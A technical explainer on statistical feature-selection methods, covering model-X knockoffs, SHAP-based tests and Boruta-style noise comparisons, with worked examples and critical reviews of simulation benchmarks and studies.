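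Barber and Candès proved that this rule, which they call knockoff+, keeps the false discovery rate at or below q in their linear setting when there are at least as many rows as features. Without the added 1, the rule controls only a slightly different quantity, which has 1/q added to the number of selected features in the denominator. The difference matters most when few features are selected. The added 1 also means that knockoff+ selects either no features or at least 1/q features, because even with no negative values the ratio is one divided by the number selected. At a target of 0.10, the minimum is ten features.

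One training run is enough for this guarantee. The knockoff rule estimates how common chance correlations with the outcome are from the features that scored lower than their knockoffs in that run. Averaging over more runs cannot remove these correlations.

The guarantee concerns the average over many hypothetical datasets. A single list can contain a much larger share of false discoveries than q.

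### When the feature distribution is wrong

Model-X knockoffs require no assumption about how the outcome depends on the features, but they do require the joint distribution of the features, which analysts almost never know exactly. Ren and Barber point out that rows without a recorded outcome can help estimate this distribution. In genetics, for example, there may be far more people with sequenced genomes than people with a diagnosis.

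A poor estimate brings back the original problem. If the analyst estimated the correlation between the two proteins at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the method above would produce a knockoff of X₂ with a correlation of only 0.30 with Y, compared with 0.57 for X₂. X₂ would then usually beat its knockoff. Shadows are the extreme case, since an analyst who assumed that all the features were independent would use them as knockoffs.

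Barber, Candès and Samworth showed how far the false discovery rate can exceed its target when the distributions are estimated poorly. As Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026) explain in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs*, the excess is at most an amount that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the estimated distributions are from the true ones. Small errors therefore do limited harm. But calculating the bound requires the true distribution, so an analyst with real data can't simply calculate how far off the rate might be.

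Matching the correlations is not always enough. A normally distributed knockoff of a yes/no feature has the right correlations but takes thousands of different values, so the two columns are easy to tell apart. A tree model would also favour the knockoff, because it has more places to split.

### Combining several runs

Because knockoffs are random, two analysts with the same data can get different lists of selected features. Ren and Barber address this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. Ren and Barber could not prove that a more obvious method, selecting the features that appear in most runs, controls the false discovery rate.

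In each run, a feature that the knockoff rule selects gets a score of

p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)

where p is the number of features in the table, and a feature that it doesn't select gets zero. These scores are e-values only in a looser sense, because their averages are bounded in total and not one by one, but that is enough for the proof. The analyst averages each feature's scores over all the runs. The final list contains the k features with the highest averages, where k is the largest number for which all of them reach p/(qk).

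Suppose a table has 50 features, and every run selects 12 and has one on the negative side, as in the example above. Each selected feature scores 50/2 = 25 in that run. If 11 features appear in every run and two others each fill the twelfth place in half the runs, the 11 average 25 and the other two average 12.5. The threshold for a list of 11 is 50/(0.2 × 11), or 22.7, so the 11 pass and the other two don't.

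Ren and Barber prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate for any number of runs. Unlike the binomial and Mann–Whitney tests, it doesn't count repeated runs as new data, because the average of a feature's scores doesn't grow as runs are added.

### Shapley values as the score

The knockoff guarantee does not depend on how good the importance score is, since a poor score only reduces power. The global SHAP score can therefore replace the lasso. Thanasutives and colleagues define the statistic W, which they call SHAP-DS, as a feature's mean absolute Shapley value minus that of its knockoff. W correctly changes sign when a feature and its knockoff are swapped if training involves no randomness and gives the same result whatever the order of the columns.

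The second condition is stricter than necessary. Random forests and boosted trees also qualify if their random choices treat all columns alike. A program that breaks ties by column position fails the first condition, but putting the columns in random order before training solves this.

Thanasutives and colleagues used SHAP-DS to discover differential equations from noisy measurements. The outcome is the rate of change of a quantity u, such as the height of a wave, and the features are terms that might appear in its equation, such as u², the slope of u or the product of the two. These terms are strongly correlated because they all come from the same measurements. The researchers tested the method on five known equations or pairs of equations. For each, they generated 100 sets of normal knockoffs and combined them with Ren and Barber's procedure.

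The filter never lost a true term. At the strictest setting, with a target of about 0.25, it selected exactly the right terms for two of the five systems. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and has two terms, it selected seven terms, of which five (71 per cent) were false. The false share was 50 per cent for Burgers' equation and 36 per cent for each of two linked reaction–diffusion equations. It averaged about 28 per cent across the seven equations that make up the five systems. Later steps, which have no error guarantee, removed the false terms.

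An average of 28 per cent is compatible with the theory, but seven equations are too few to confirm it. The software raises the target automatically when it finds too few terms, so the guarantee applies only to the highest target it may use. That maximum was one-third at the strictest setting, but it is 1 by default, which provides no guarantee. Gaussian knockoffs are also questionable here, because u and u² cannot both be Gaussian.

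The experiment reveals little about Shapley values in complex models because it used a linear regression. In that model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so SHAP-DS compares the coefficients of a feature and its knockoff, much as the lasso version does. Two other statistics, which measure how the model's output changes when features and knockoffs are swapped, led to the same selections, and SHAP-DS differed only in being faster. The argument about signs would also hold for TreeSHAP scores from a boosted model, but the experiment did not test them.

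### Knockoffs inside a language model

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each unit stands for one recognisable concept, but with 32,768 units, many will correlate with any given topic by chance.

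The study asked which units carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The table had a row for each of 4,096 sentences and a column for each of the 512 units with the highest average activity. Enkhbayar generated normal knockoffs and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns. He scored each unit by subtracting its knockoff's absolute coefficient from its own, so the scores came from regression coefficients rather than Shapley values. At a target of 0.10, knockoff+ selected 129 units, about 25 per cent of the 512.

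A unit can miss the cut-off because its effect is weak, so the study's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carry noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. 332 units scored higher than their knockoffs and at most 180 scored lower. Since uninformative units should do each equally often, the surplus suggests that at least 150 or so were informative. Enkhbayar also describes the units with the most negative W as actively misleading, but the method relies on uninformative units producing negative values by chance, so a few large negative values are expected.

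A more basic problem is that the study used normally distributed knockoffs. One of the highest-ranked units was active on only 5 per cent of sentences, so its column is mostly zeros, whereas a normal knockoff almost never equals zero. The real column is therefore easy to tell from its knockoff, and the swap requirement clearly fails for such units. The study did not measure how this affects the false discovery rate. It also used a single random seed, although another set of knockoffs could have given a different list, and it reported accuracy only on the training sentences.

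Finally, the test accounts only for the other 511 units in the table. A unit may be selected only because it correlates with an informative one among the 32,256 left out, as X₂ would be if nobody had measured X₁.

### SHAP-XRT: testing one prediction

Other tests leave the training data unchanged. SHAP-XRT (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) examines a single prediction of an already trained model. It builds on the conditional randomisation test, in which the analyst replaces one feature with random values drawn from its distribution given the other features, and checks whether the real values stand out from the random ones.

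To test whether a patient's fever matters to a model that already knows about the cough, SHAP-XRT works as follows:

1. Keep the patient's values for fever and cough, draw all the other features from their distribution given those two, and record the model's output.
2. Keep only the value for cough, draw everything else, including fever, and record the output. Do this K times.
3. Count the outputs from step 2 that are at least as high as the one from step 1, add one, and divide by K + 1.

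The result is a p-value of the kind Phipson and Smyth recommend. The null hypothesis is that revealing the fever does not change the distribution of the model's output for this patient. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the test is valid for any fixed model whose output lies between 0 and 1, provided the analyst can draw from the true conditional distributions. If the analyst averages enough draws at each step before comparing, any feature that raises the average output gets the lowest possible p-value. Averaging is legitimate because the hypothesis is about the model, and each extra draw gives more information about the model.

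The main result connects these tests to Shapley values. There is one SHAP-XRT test for each set of known features in the Shapley formula. Twice the average of their p-values, with the formula's weights, is itself a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the feature makes no difference to any set. If φ is the conditional Shapley value, the expected size of this combined p-value, without averaging over draws, is at most

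2 × (1 − φ × K / (K + 1))

A high Shapley value therefore guarantees a low p-value on average, but the bound is too loose for most practical uses. For an expected p-value of 0.05, φ has to be about 0.98, so one feature has to move the prediction almost all the way from 0 to 1. When φ is below 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. In the earlier example of a tree that outputs 1 only for patients with both fever and cough, each symptom has a Shapley value of 0.375 for a patient with both. The bound is about 1.25, even though the prediction depends on both symptoms.

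SHAP-XRT also never uses the recorded outcome. If a forest has overfitted to passenger ID numbers, as Loecher's did, the test can correctly find that a passenger's ID number affected the prediction, even though ID numbers are unrelated to survival. Like conditional Shapley values, the test can also flag a feature that the model doesn't use.

### The φ-test: a linear summary of the model

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) also start from a trained model in *φ-test*, but try to give each feature a p-value over the whole table. Their method keeps the features with the highest global SHAP scores. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from these features, using a procedure such as the lasso to drop some. The null hypothesis for each remaining feature is that its coefficient in this regression is zero.

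Choosing features and testing them on the same data makes them look better than they are. The φ-test corrects for this with selective inference, which calculates how likely a result is among only the datasets that would have led to the same selection. Kim and colleagues state that, once selected, a feature whose true coefficient is zero has at most a 5 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05.

The proof assumes that the model's outputs equal a linear function of the features plus independent normal noise. But a trained model has no such noise, because it always gives the same output for the same row. The regression's errors come from curvature or interaction, but the proof treats them as random. The proof also holds the model and the rows fixed, so the outputs are fixed too and nothing is random. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida,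 Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version of the φ-test offers only nominal estimates of uncertainty, with no guarantee that accounts for the selection.

The experiments in the original paper did not use the correction either. Kim and colleagues selected features on one half of the training data and ran ordinary t-tests on the other half. In a model of air quality, four of the five selected features had p-values near zero and the fifth, nitrogen dioxide, had 0.12. If the rows are a random sample, splitting them removes the bias from selection, but the p-values still describe the linear summary, which can differ greatly from the model. On one of the four datasets, about the movements of a robot arm, a linear regression on all eight features explained only about half as much of the variance as the XGBoost model it was meant to summarise. If a model outputs x² and x is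 spread evenly around zero, the linear summary would give a coefficient of about zero to the only feature the model uses.

### Exact tests after Shapley-based selection

Shida and colleagues apply selective inference to the recorded outcome, where random noise is a more natural assumption. Their score is a Shapley value of the loss, calculated by refitting a regression for every subset of the features and measuring how much each feature reduces the error. The regressions can follow curves, because they combine many bell-shaped functions of the features, whose positions and widths are fixed without reference to the outcome. The analyst selects the k features with the highest scores and tests one of them:

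1. Divide the list of outcomes into a part that could reflect the tested feature's effect and a remainder.
2. Keep the remainder fixed, and imagine making the first part larger or smaller without changing its pattern.
3. Find every size at which the procedure would have selected the same k features and the same regression penalty.
4. Calculate the probability, among those sizes only, of one at least as large as the observed size if the feature had no effect.

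Step 3 is possible because each score is a quadratic function of the outcomes, so the program only has to solve quadratic inequalities. The p-value from step 4 is exact, so when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls below 0.05 in exactly 5 per cent of the datasets that lead to the same selection. The proof requires independent normal noise with a known variance, but the true relationship between inputs and outcome can have any shape.

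In simulations with ten uninformative features and between 20 and 60 rows, the exact test's false-positive rate stayed near 5 per cent, while the rate for a test that ignored the selection was higher. A Bonferroni correction for every possible selection and penalty, which multiplies each p-value by 1,530 in this set-up, was far too strict. On eight real datasets with 20 rows each, the exact test rejected the null hypothesis in 11 to 77 per cent of samples, compared with at most 8 per cent for Bonferroni, though nobody knows which of those rejections were correct. With 60 rows, Bonferroni did slightly better on two of the datasets.

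The method is practical only for tables with few features. With 20 features, each score requires comparing models for 524,288 subsets of the other features. The proof does not cover boosted trees or random forests. The guarantee applies to one feature at a time, so testing all the selected features needs a further correction.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also shows less than rejecting conditional independence. Under the null hypothesis, the feature would not reduce the loss in the absence of noise, whichever of the other selected features the regression already includes. This includes a regression with no other features, where X₂ is useful because it stands in for X₁. The null hypothesis is therefore false for X₂, and the test can rightly reject it even though X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is included. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features selected together can share a single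 null hypothesis. If the regressions used one linear term per protein and both X₁ and X₂ were selected, they would get exactly the same p-value.

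## How well the methods find planted features

There are no proven limits on the error rates of powershap, LLpowershap or BorutaShap, so the case for them depends on experiments. In the most useful experiments, researchers simulate a table in which they know which features are informative, run the method, and count how many informative and uninformative features it selects.

### The shared simulation

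Verhaeghe and colleagues designed a simulation to test powershap, and Madakkatel and Hyppönen repeated it with LLpowershap added. Both teams used make_classification, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that generates tables with a yes/no outcome. It places clusters of points at the corners of a hypercube with one dimension for each informative feature, and assigns each cluster to one of the two outcomes. The remaining columns are noise.

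The tables had 5,000 rows and 20, 100, 250 or 500 features, of which 10, 33, 50 or 90 per cent were informative. Madakkatel and Hyppönen added tables with only 3 per cent informative features, to imitate medical datasets in which few columns are related to a rare disease. They also repeated everything with 10,000 rows. Each combination had five tables, generated with different random seeds. Verhaeghe and colleagues left out redundant and duplicate features because they considered them impossible to tell apart from truly informative ones.

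With 20 features, all four Shapley-based methods found every informative one. These are the results for 500 features, with the figure for 5,000 rows before the slash and the figure for 10,000 rows after it:

| Informative features | LLpowershap | Powershap | BorutaShap | Shapicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 34 / 47 | 42 / 49 |
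| 165 | 157 / 165 | 154 / 165 | 67 / 104 | 79 / 111 |
| 250 | 201 / 250 | 214 / 248 | 66 / 140 | 85 / 137 |
| 450 | 244 / 374 | 260 / 394 | 63 / 135 | 81 / 149 |
| Uninformative features selected | 0.88 / 0.36 | 3.92 / 2.56 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 1.04 / 2.36 |

The last row is an average over 25 tables, five for each number of informative features, so BorutaShap's 0.04 means it selected one uninformative feature across all 25. But when there were 250 informative features, it missed about three-quarters of them. Powershap found more than three times as many of the 250 as BorutaShap did, though it also selected about four uninformative features per table. LLpowershap found slightly fewer of the 250 than powershap but selected less than a quarter as many uninformative features.

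In the tables with 500 features, 314 were uninformative on average. About 1.2 per cent of these uninformative features passed powershap's test and 0.3 per cent passed LLpowershap's. In the smaller tables, powershap's rate was between 1 and 3 per cent. These rates are far below the 42 per cent that would pass if a feature's score were the same in every run, so the variation between runs excludes most uninformative features, at least in this simulation.

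A rate of 1.2 per cent matters more when few features are informative. If the rate were the same for every table, powershap would select about six uninformative features along with the 15 informative ones in the first row, so nearly 30 per cent of its selections would be uninformative. For LLpowershap, the share would be about 8 per cent.

### Why informative features go missing

BorutaShap seemed to reach a limit, finding 67, 66 and 63 features when 165, 250 and 450 were informative. The maximum-shadow rule is probably part of the reason, but shapicant, which doesn't use shadows, also levelled off, at about 80 features.

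Verhaeghe and colleagues blame underfitting, meaning the model has not learned all the patterns in the data. When hundreds of features jointly determine one outcome, each contributes little. A model with 250 trees trained on 5,000 rows may use some of them no more than it uses noise, and no selection rule can recover a feature the model has barely used. Doubling the number of rows helped all four methods, as we would expect if underfitting were the cause.

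Powershap and LLpowershap also trained their models with early stopping, which BorutaShap and shapicant did not support in their default modes. Without it, their models could keep fitting chance patterns, which would raise the noise scores that informative features had to beat. Early stopping, rather than the selection rules, may therefore explain part of the gap between the two pairs, but neither paper tested this.

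Powershap has an optional convergence mode that deals with underfitting. It removes the features it has already selected and runs again on the rest until it finds nothing more, so strong features no longer crowd out weak ones. On tables with 500 features, 450 of them informative, this raised the share found from about 38 per cent (170 features) to 73 per cent (330) without adding noise features. However, it took as long as shapicant, the slowest Shapley-based method in the comparison.

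Two tests that examine one feature at a time did surprisingly well on the same tables. With 450 informative features and 5,000 rows, the chi-squared test found 288, more than any Shapley-based method, and it selected no uninformative features in any of the simulations. But when only 50 features were informative, it found 28, while powershap and LLpowershap found all 50. Doubling the rows did not help it, probably because some features in this simulation distinguish the two outcomes only in combination with others, and a test of single features cannot detect those with any number of rows.

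### When more rows make things worse

In Madakkatel and Hyppönen's results, shapicant found 85 of 250 informative features with 5,000 rows and 137 with 10,000, although they write that it, like the simple tests, did not improve with more rows. It also selected more noise. In tables with 20 features, the average number of uninformative features it selected rose from 1.12 to 5.84, nearly half of the 12.6 that these tables contained on average. The number also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 5.78.

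This is surprising, because shuffling the outcome should make the test too strict. One possible explanation is that TreeSHAP usually measures a boosted classifier's output in log-odds, which spreads near-certain predictions far apart. A model that fits the real outcome well makes many such predictions, and a chance split can move them a long way. A model trained on shuffled outcomes makes predictions closer to even odds, so its noise scores may be too small for a fair comparison.

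### Tests with correlated features

The uninformative features in the shared simulation are independent of all the others, so none of them is like the protein X₂, which predicts survival only because it correlates with X₁. Both papers also acknowledge that make_classification produces relatively easy problems. In both, the developers of a new method compared it with competitors run at their default settings. Madakkatel and Hyppönen point out that BorutaShap and shapicant might benefit from better-tuned models.

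Independent researchers have tested Boruta on correlated features. In *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data*, Li, Gan and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 rows with 50 features, ten of which determined the outcome. When the features were independent, Boruta selected exactly those ten. They then replaced five of the noise columns with mixtures of informative and uninformative features. Boruta still found all ten informative features but also selected five others.

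Four of the five were mixtures, which carry information about the outcome. The fifth was an uninformative ingredient of one of the mixtures and had no relationship with the outcome on its own. The forest could probably use it to work out how much of the mixture came from the informative ingredients. A feature can therefore score higher than its shadows by helping the model interpret another feature, even if neither adds information once the ten real causes are known.

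In a larger study, *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection*, Arabi Belaghi, Yurekli and colleagues (2026) compared Boruta with the lasso and the elastic net, a variant of the lasso that tends to keep correlated features together. They simulated 36 scenarios 1,000 times each. The features were ordered, and the correlation between two features d positions apart was ρᵈ, with ρ set to 0.40, 0.75 or 0.95.

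In the scenarios with ten informative and ten uninformative features, Boruta found nearly all the informative ones. But when ρ was 0.95, it also had the highest false-positive rate of the three methods, and that rate tended to rise as the number of rows grew from 100 to 500. This is expected from the example of X₂, because at this setting even the most distant uninformative feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the nearest informative one. All ten "false positives" were therefore informative in the sense that Boruta is designed to detect, though redundant.

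With only 50 rows and up to 500 uninformative features, Boruta's false-positive rate stayed low, and it found almost all the informative features when the correlation ρ was 0.95 but far fewer when ρ was 0.40. The informative features were adjacent, so when ρ was high, each one also carried some of its neighbours' predictive information. When the effects were very weak, all three methods missed most of the informative features.

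In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) test their own method, which compares each feature with the best of up to five noise columns, on simulated tables with 50 features, 20 of them informative. They report that Boruta made more false discoveries as correlations grew, while model-X knockoffs were too cautious. They conclude that their method struck a better balance than the other two.

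That conclusion depends on an inconsistent definition of an error. The paper's null hypothesis is that a feature is independent of the outcome, but in the simulation every feature correlates with every other. Even an uninformative feature is then generally related to the outcome, so Boruta is right to reject the null hypothesis. The knockoff results on real data are also odd. Knockoffs kept every feature on six of the eight datasets in the main comparison, which does not fit well with the description of the method as cautious, and *When Features Beat Noise* does not explain this.

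None of these three studies tested powershap, LLpowershap or shapicant on correlated features. The same problem should affect them, since they too select features that do better than noise with no link to the outcome. It may be less severe with boosted trees, which by default usually consider every column at each split, so X₂ would have to compete with X₁ every time.

### What accuracy on real data can show

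Nobody knows which features of a real dataset are informative, so researchers train a new model on the selected features and measure how well it predicts. Madakkatel and Hyppönen did this for seven selection methods on four datasets, using two kinds of boosted trees and two accuracy measures, for 16 comparisons. LLpowershap had the best average rank, 2.2. The F-test, which checks each feature separately for a linear relationship with the outcome, came second with 2.5, ahead of powershap with 3.6 and shapicant with 4.4. BorutaShap came last with 6.9.

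The differences between the first four were not statistically significant. The 16 comparisons come from only four datasets and are not independent, so even the significant differences are less certain than they look. The F-test also kept many more features. On Gina, a dataset of handwritten digits, it selected 405 of 784 features while LLpowershap selected 123, and their cross-validation accuracy was about the same.

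Predictive accuracy is a weak test of feature selection because very different lists of features can predict equally well. Arabi Belaghi and colleagues applied their three methods to measurements of 2,565 small RNA molecules in blood samples from women with and without ovarian cancer. Boruta selected 135 molecules, the elastic net 51 and the lasso 19. A model trained on any of these lists ranked a random cancer patient above a random healthy person more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

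The largest independent benchmark gave similar results. *A comparison of random forest variable selection methods for regression modeling* (O'Connell, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on 59 datasets, splitting each dataset 20 times. Boruta was among the best. It typically removed 44 per cent of the features, and an ordinary random forest trained on the rest explained a median of 66 per cent of the variance in the outcome, compared with 63 per cent without any selection. Keeping every feature with a permutation importance above zero gave 64 per cent, but typically removed only 5 per cent of the features. A rule that lets most noise through can therefore be nearly as accurate as Boruta. The benchmark included no Shapley-based methods.

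Unlike the other benchmark datasets, Madelon is artificial, and Li and colleagues confirm that only 20 of its 500 features are useful. LLpowershap selected 21 features, so at least one was uninformative, and shapicant selected 26, so at least six were. In Li and colleagues' tests, Boruta selected 20 features, which raised the accuracy of a random forest from 68.5 to 88.8 per cent. A version of Boruta that used impurity importance selected only 16 and reached 89.2 per cent, so one could not tell from the accuracy that it had missed at least four useful features.

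### Changing the learner changes the selection

The two papers that share a simulation also share three real datasets, but they used different learners, the programs that train the model. Verhaeghe and colleagues used CatBoost. Madakkatel and Hyppönen switched to XGBoost because CatBoost could not provide the loss-based Shapley values that LLpowershap needs. Both programs build boosted trees, yet the same selection methods chose very different numbers of features:

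| Dataset (features) | Powershap, CatBoost / XGBoost | BorutaShap, CatBoost / XGBoost | Shapicant, CatBoost / XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (500) | 22 / 10 | 10 / 6 | 30 / 26 |
| Gina (784) | 105 / 43 | 37 / 15 | 106 / 41 |
| Scene (294) | 36 / 20 | 14 / 7 | 56 / 19 |

Every method selected fewer features with XGBoost than with CatBoost, usually about half as many or less. This could be because, as Madakkatel and Hyppönen describe, XGBoost uses only one of several perfectly correlated features and the others get a Shapley value of zero, while CatBoost spreads the credit among all of them. On Madelon, powershap selected 22 features with CatBoost, including at least two uninformative ones. With XGBoost it selected ten, so it missed at least half of the useful ones.

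The two papers may differ in more than the learner. The chi-squared test does not train a model, yet it selected 328 features from Gina in one paper and 628 in the other. The F-test selected the same number of features from Madelon and Gina in both papers and nearly the same number from Scene, so the data were probably the same and the discrepancy specific to the chi-squared test.

In the simulation, where the features were not copies of one another, XGBoost had the opposite effect. With 450 informative features and 5,000 rows, powershap found about 170 using CatBoost and 260 using XGBoost. Neither learner, therefore, always gives the longer list.

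Settings within one learner can matter as much. *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* used Boruta to select genes that distinguish 33 types of cancer in 10,469 tumours. Boruta confirmed 472 genes on average with trees limited to a depth of 5, and 1,659 with unlimited depth. BorutaPy's documentation recommends depths between 3 and 7.

The study measured overlap by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. For the 500 highest-ranked genes, the overlap between depth 5 and unlimited depth was 0.37. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of 0.84 at depth 5 and 0.93 at unlimited depth, so chance cannot explain the lower overlap between depths. Repeating the analysis on different splits of the data gave almost the same numbers.

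A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 splits. With 33 cancers to separate, it uses them on the broadest differences and rarely splits on the genes that distinguish similar cancers, so those genes score no higher than their shadows. With only five subtypes of breast cancer to separate, unrestricted trees were much shallower, and a depth limit of 5 made little difference.

The problem showed up in accuracy only when the gene list was short. Logistic regression on the top 50 genes averaged 81 per cent accuracy across cancer types at depth 5 and 89 per cent at unlimited depth. With 1,000 genes, accuracy was between 93 and 94 per cent at every depth. The study used impurity scores, not Shapley values, but a gene that no tree splits on can't pass with either.

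### Run times

Verhaeghe and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop. On five datasets, powershap took between 34 seconds and 8 minutes, which was 52 to 85 per cent of BorutaShap's time and 15 to 30 per cent of shapicant's. Forward selection, which adds one feature at a time and retrains the model for every candidate, took 19 hours on Gina, compared with 3 minutes for powershap.

LLpowershap is slower than powershap because it uses interventional TreeSHAP, which compares every row with a background sample of up to 1,024 others. In Madakkatel and Hyppönen's tests, LLpowershap was faster than BorutaShap on Madelon but slower on Gina and Scene. On their largest dataset, which had 2,828 features for more than 450,000 people, powershap was the fastest of the Shapley-based selection methods, followed by LLpowershap, BorutaShap and shapicant.

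The learner affects these times too. Li and colleagues ran BorutaShap with random forests on a 128-core processor, and it took more than five hours on a dataset of CT scans, compared with 26 minutes for Boruta. On two other datasets, BorutaShap took about eight hours and Boruta less than half an hour. These results are hard to reconcile with Keany's report that SHAP scores made the method faster. The likely cause is the deep trees of a random forest, which slow TreeSHAP down. Limiting the depth would save time, but in the cancer study it lost more than two-thirds of the confirmed genes while cutting a Boruta run from 84 minutes to 23.

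## Informative, redundant and necessary features

In the studies with correlated features, some of the "false positives" that Boruta selected carried information about the outcome. Whether selecting them was a mistake depends on the analyst's goal. Boruta's stated aim is all-relevant selection, which means finding every feature that carries information about the outcome. In minimal-optimal selection, the goal is the smallest set of features that predicts the outcome as well as all the features together.

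### Degrees of relevance

Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, gave both aims exact definitions. They sort features by what each one reveals about the outcome Y once other features are known:

- A feature is strongly relevant, or necessary, if it provides information that all the other features together do not. The hypothesis that knockoffs test is false for exactly these features.
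- A feature is weakly relevant, or redundant, if it is not necessary but provides information once some set of other features is known. The set can be empty, in which case the feature is informative by itself.
- A feature is irrelevant if it provides no information, whichever other features are known.

All-relevant selection should return both the necessary and the redundant features. For minimal-optimal selection, Nilsson and colleagues prove that the smallest set that preserves every predicted probability contains exactly the necessary features. They assume a strictly positive distribution, which means roughly that every combination of feature values is possible. If the analyst needs only yes-or-no predictions, the set can be smaller. For example, if X lies between 0 and 1 and the chance of a "yes" is X/2, then X is necessary for predicting the probability, but the best guess is always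 "no".

All-relevant selection is much harder because a feature may help only in combination with one particular set of others, and Nilsson and colleagues prove that any set could be the one needed. Without further assumptions, a program would have to check every set, which is practical only for tables with few features. Boruta relies on a random forest to find the useful combinations, so it cannot guarantee that it will find every relevant feature.

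A small dataset in the Boruta package, which Kursa and Rudnicki describe in the manual, shows how much the two aims can differ. The outcome is the exclusive-or of two yes/no features, A and B, so it is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The table also contains "A or B", "A and B", "not A" and three unrelated columns. All-relevant selection should return the five related features, but any of three pairs is enough for perfect prediction: A with B, "not A" with B, or "A or B" with "A and B". None of the five is necessary, because the others can always replace it, so keeping only necessary features would leave none. The theorem does not apply here because some combinations, such as a "yes" for A and a "no" for "A or B", are impossible.

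Kursa and Rudnicki point out that all 20 useful features in the Madelon dataset are only weakly relevant, because 15 of them are linear combinations of the other five. They also tested Boruta on similar tables, in which two features determined the outcome by exclusive-or. Each table contained eight linear combinations of those two features and up to 3,990 noise columns. Boruta found all ten non-noise features in 20 of the 30 table sizes. The redundant features probably made this easier, because a combination such as the sum of the two original features is informative by itself.

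### A chain of causes

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a chain of three features to show that a Shapley value does not distinguish necessary features from redundant ones:

X₂ = X₁ + γ

X₃ = X₂ + δ

Y = X₃ + ε

Here X₁ and the three random terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. With nothing known, the best prediction of Y has an expected squared error of 4. Knowing X₁ lowers the error to 3, knowing X₂ lowers it to 2 and knowing X₃ lowers it to 1. If several features are known, only the one closest to Y matters. The reductions in each order are:

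| Order of arrival | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂ first (two orders) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃ first (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

X₃ alone predicts Y as well as all three features do, yet X₂ gets almost half as much credit as X₃. All of X₂'s credit comes from orders in which it is added before X₃. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a feature's importance should depend on models that omit some of the features, and an analyst who has measured X₃ would have no reason to leave it out. A noise column has a Shapley value of zero here, so with enough data all three features would pass a noise test based on these values.

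Raising the threshold would not reliably exclude the redundant features. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of two features and random error. Three more features had no effect of their own but had a correlation of 0.8 with each other and with both causes. When the correlation between the two causes was only 0.5, a random forest gave all three redundant features higher impurity importance than either cause, so any threshold strict enough to exclude them would have excluded the causes too. Their higher importance makes sense because each redundant feature partly reflects both causes, and so has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for each cause.

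### When a redundant feature beats the noise

The Shapley values in the chain measure how well the best possible model could predict Y from each set of features. BorutaShap and powershap instead score the output of one trained model. Suppose that the model has learned simply to output X₃. For a row with the values 1, 2 and 3, the Shapley values are:

| Hidden features filled in | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Noise column |
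|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionally | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditionally | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 0 |

The conditional values assign importance to X₁ and X₂ because these features help to predict X₃. Their global SHAP scores, averaged over all rows, are 0.27 and 0.48, so both score higher than the noise even though the model doesn't use them. With interventional values, X₁, X₂ and the noise all score zero.

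*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) gives a general formula for a table with two features, of which the model uses only one. The conditional Shapley value of the unused feature is half the amount by which knowing that feature changes the model's expected output. This amount depends on the data, so for the same model, an unused feature can have a positive value in one dataset and a negative value in another.

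Analysts rarely compute exact conditional Shapley values for trees. Both versions of TreeSHAP give zero to a feature that no tree splits on, so in practice a redundant feature can pass only if at least one tree splits on it. As with the two proteins, a random forest is more likely than boosted trees to split on a redundant feature.

Kursa and Rudnicki chose random forests for Boruta partly because a forest gives every feature many chances to enter a tree. Boruta's original score averages only over the trees that use the feature, so a feature in a few trees can still score high. BorutaShap loses this advantage because its global SHAP score averages over all the trees. A feature that appears in a tenth of them gets roughly a tenth of the score it would get if only those trees counted.

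### Identical columns

The learner's choice matters most when two columns contain the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if a model uses only one of m such columns, each column's conditional value is 1/m of what the used one would get alone. They confirmed this by adding redundant columns to a malware detector's data. The detector's predictions stayed the same, but credit moved at close to the predicted rate away from the features it used. Interventional values are divided this way only if the model uses the columns equally.

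Dividing the credit can make a strong feature fail. In the ten-run example, feature A had an average score of 0.215 and always beat the best of twenty shadows. If two identical columns shared its score equally, each would still win all ten runs. If three columns shared it, each would win only two, and Boruta would leave all three undecided. With five columns, each would average 0.043, less than a single noise column. (The extra columns would also bring extra shadows, making the test slightly harder still.)

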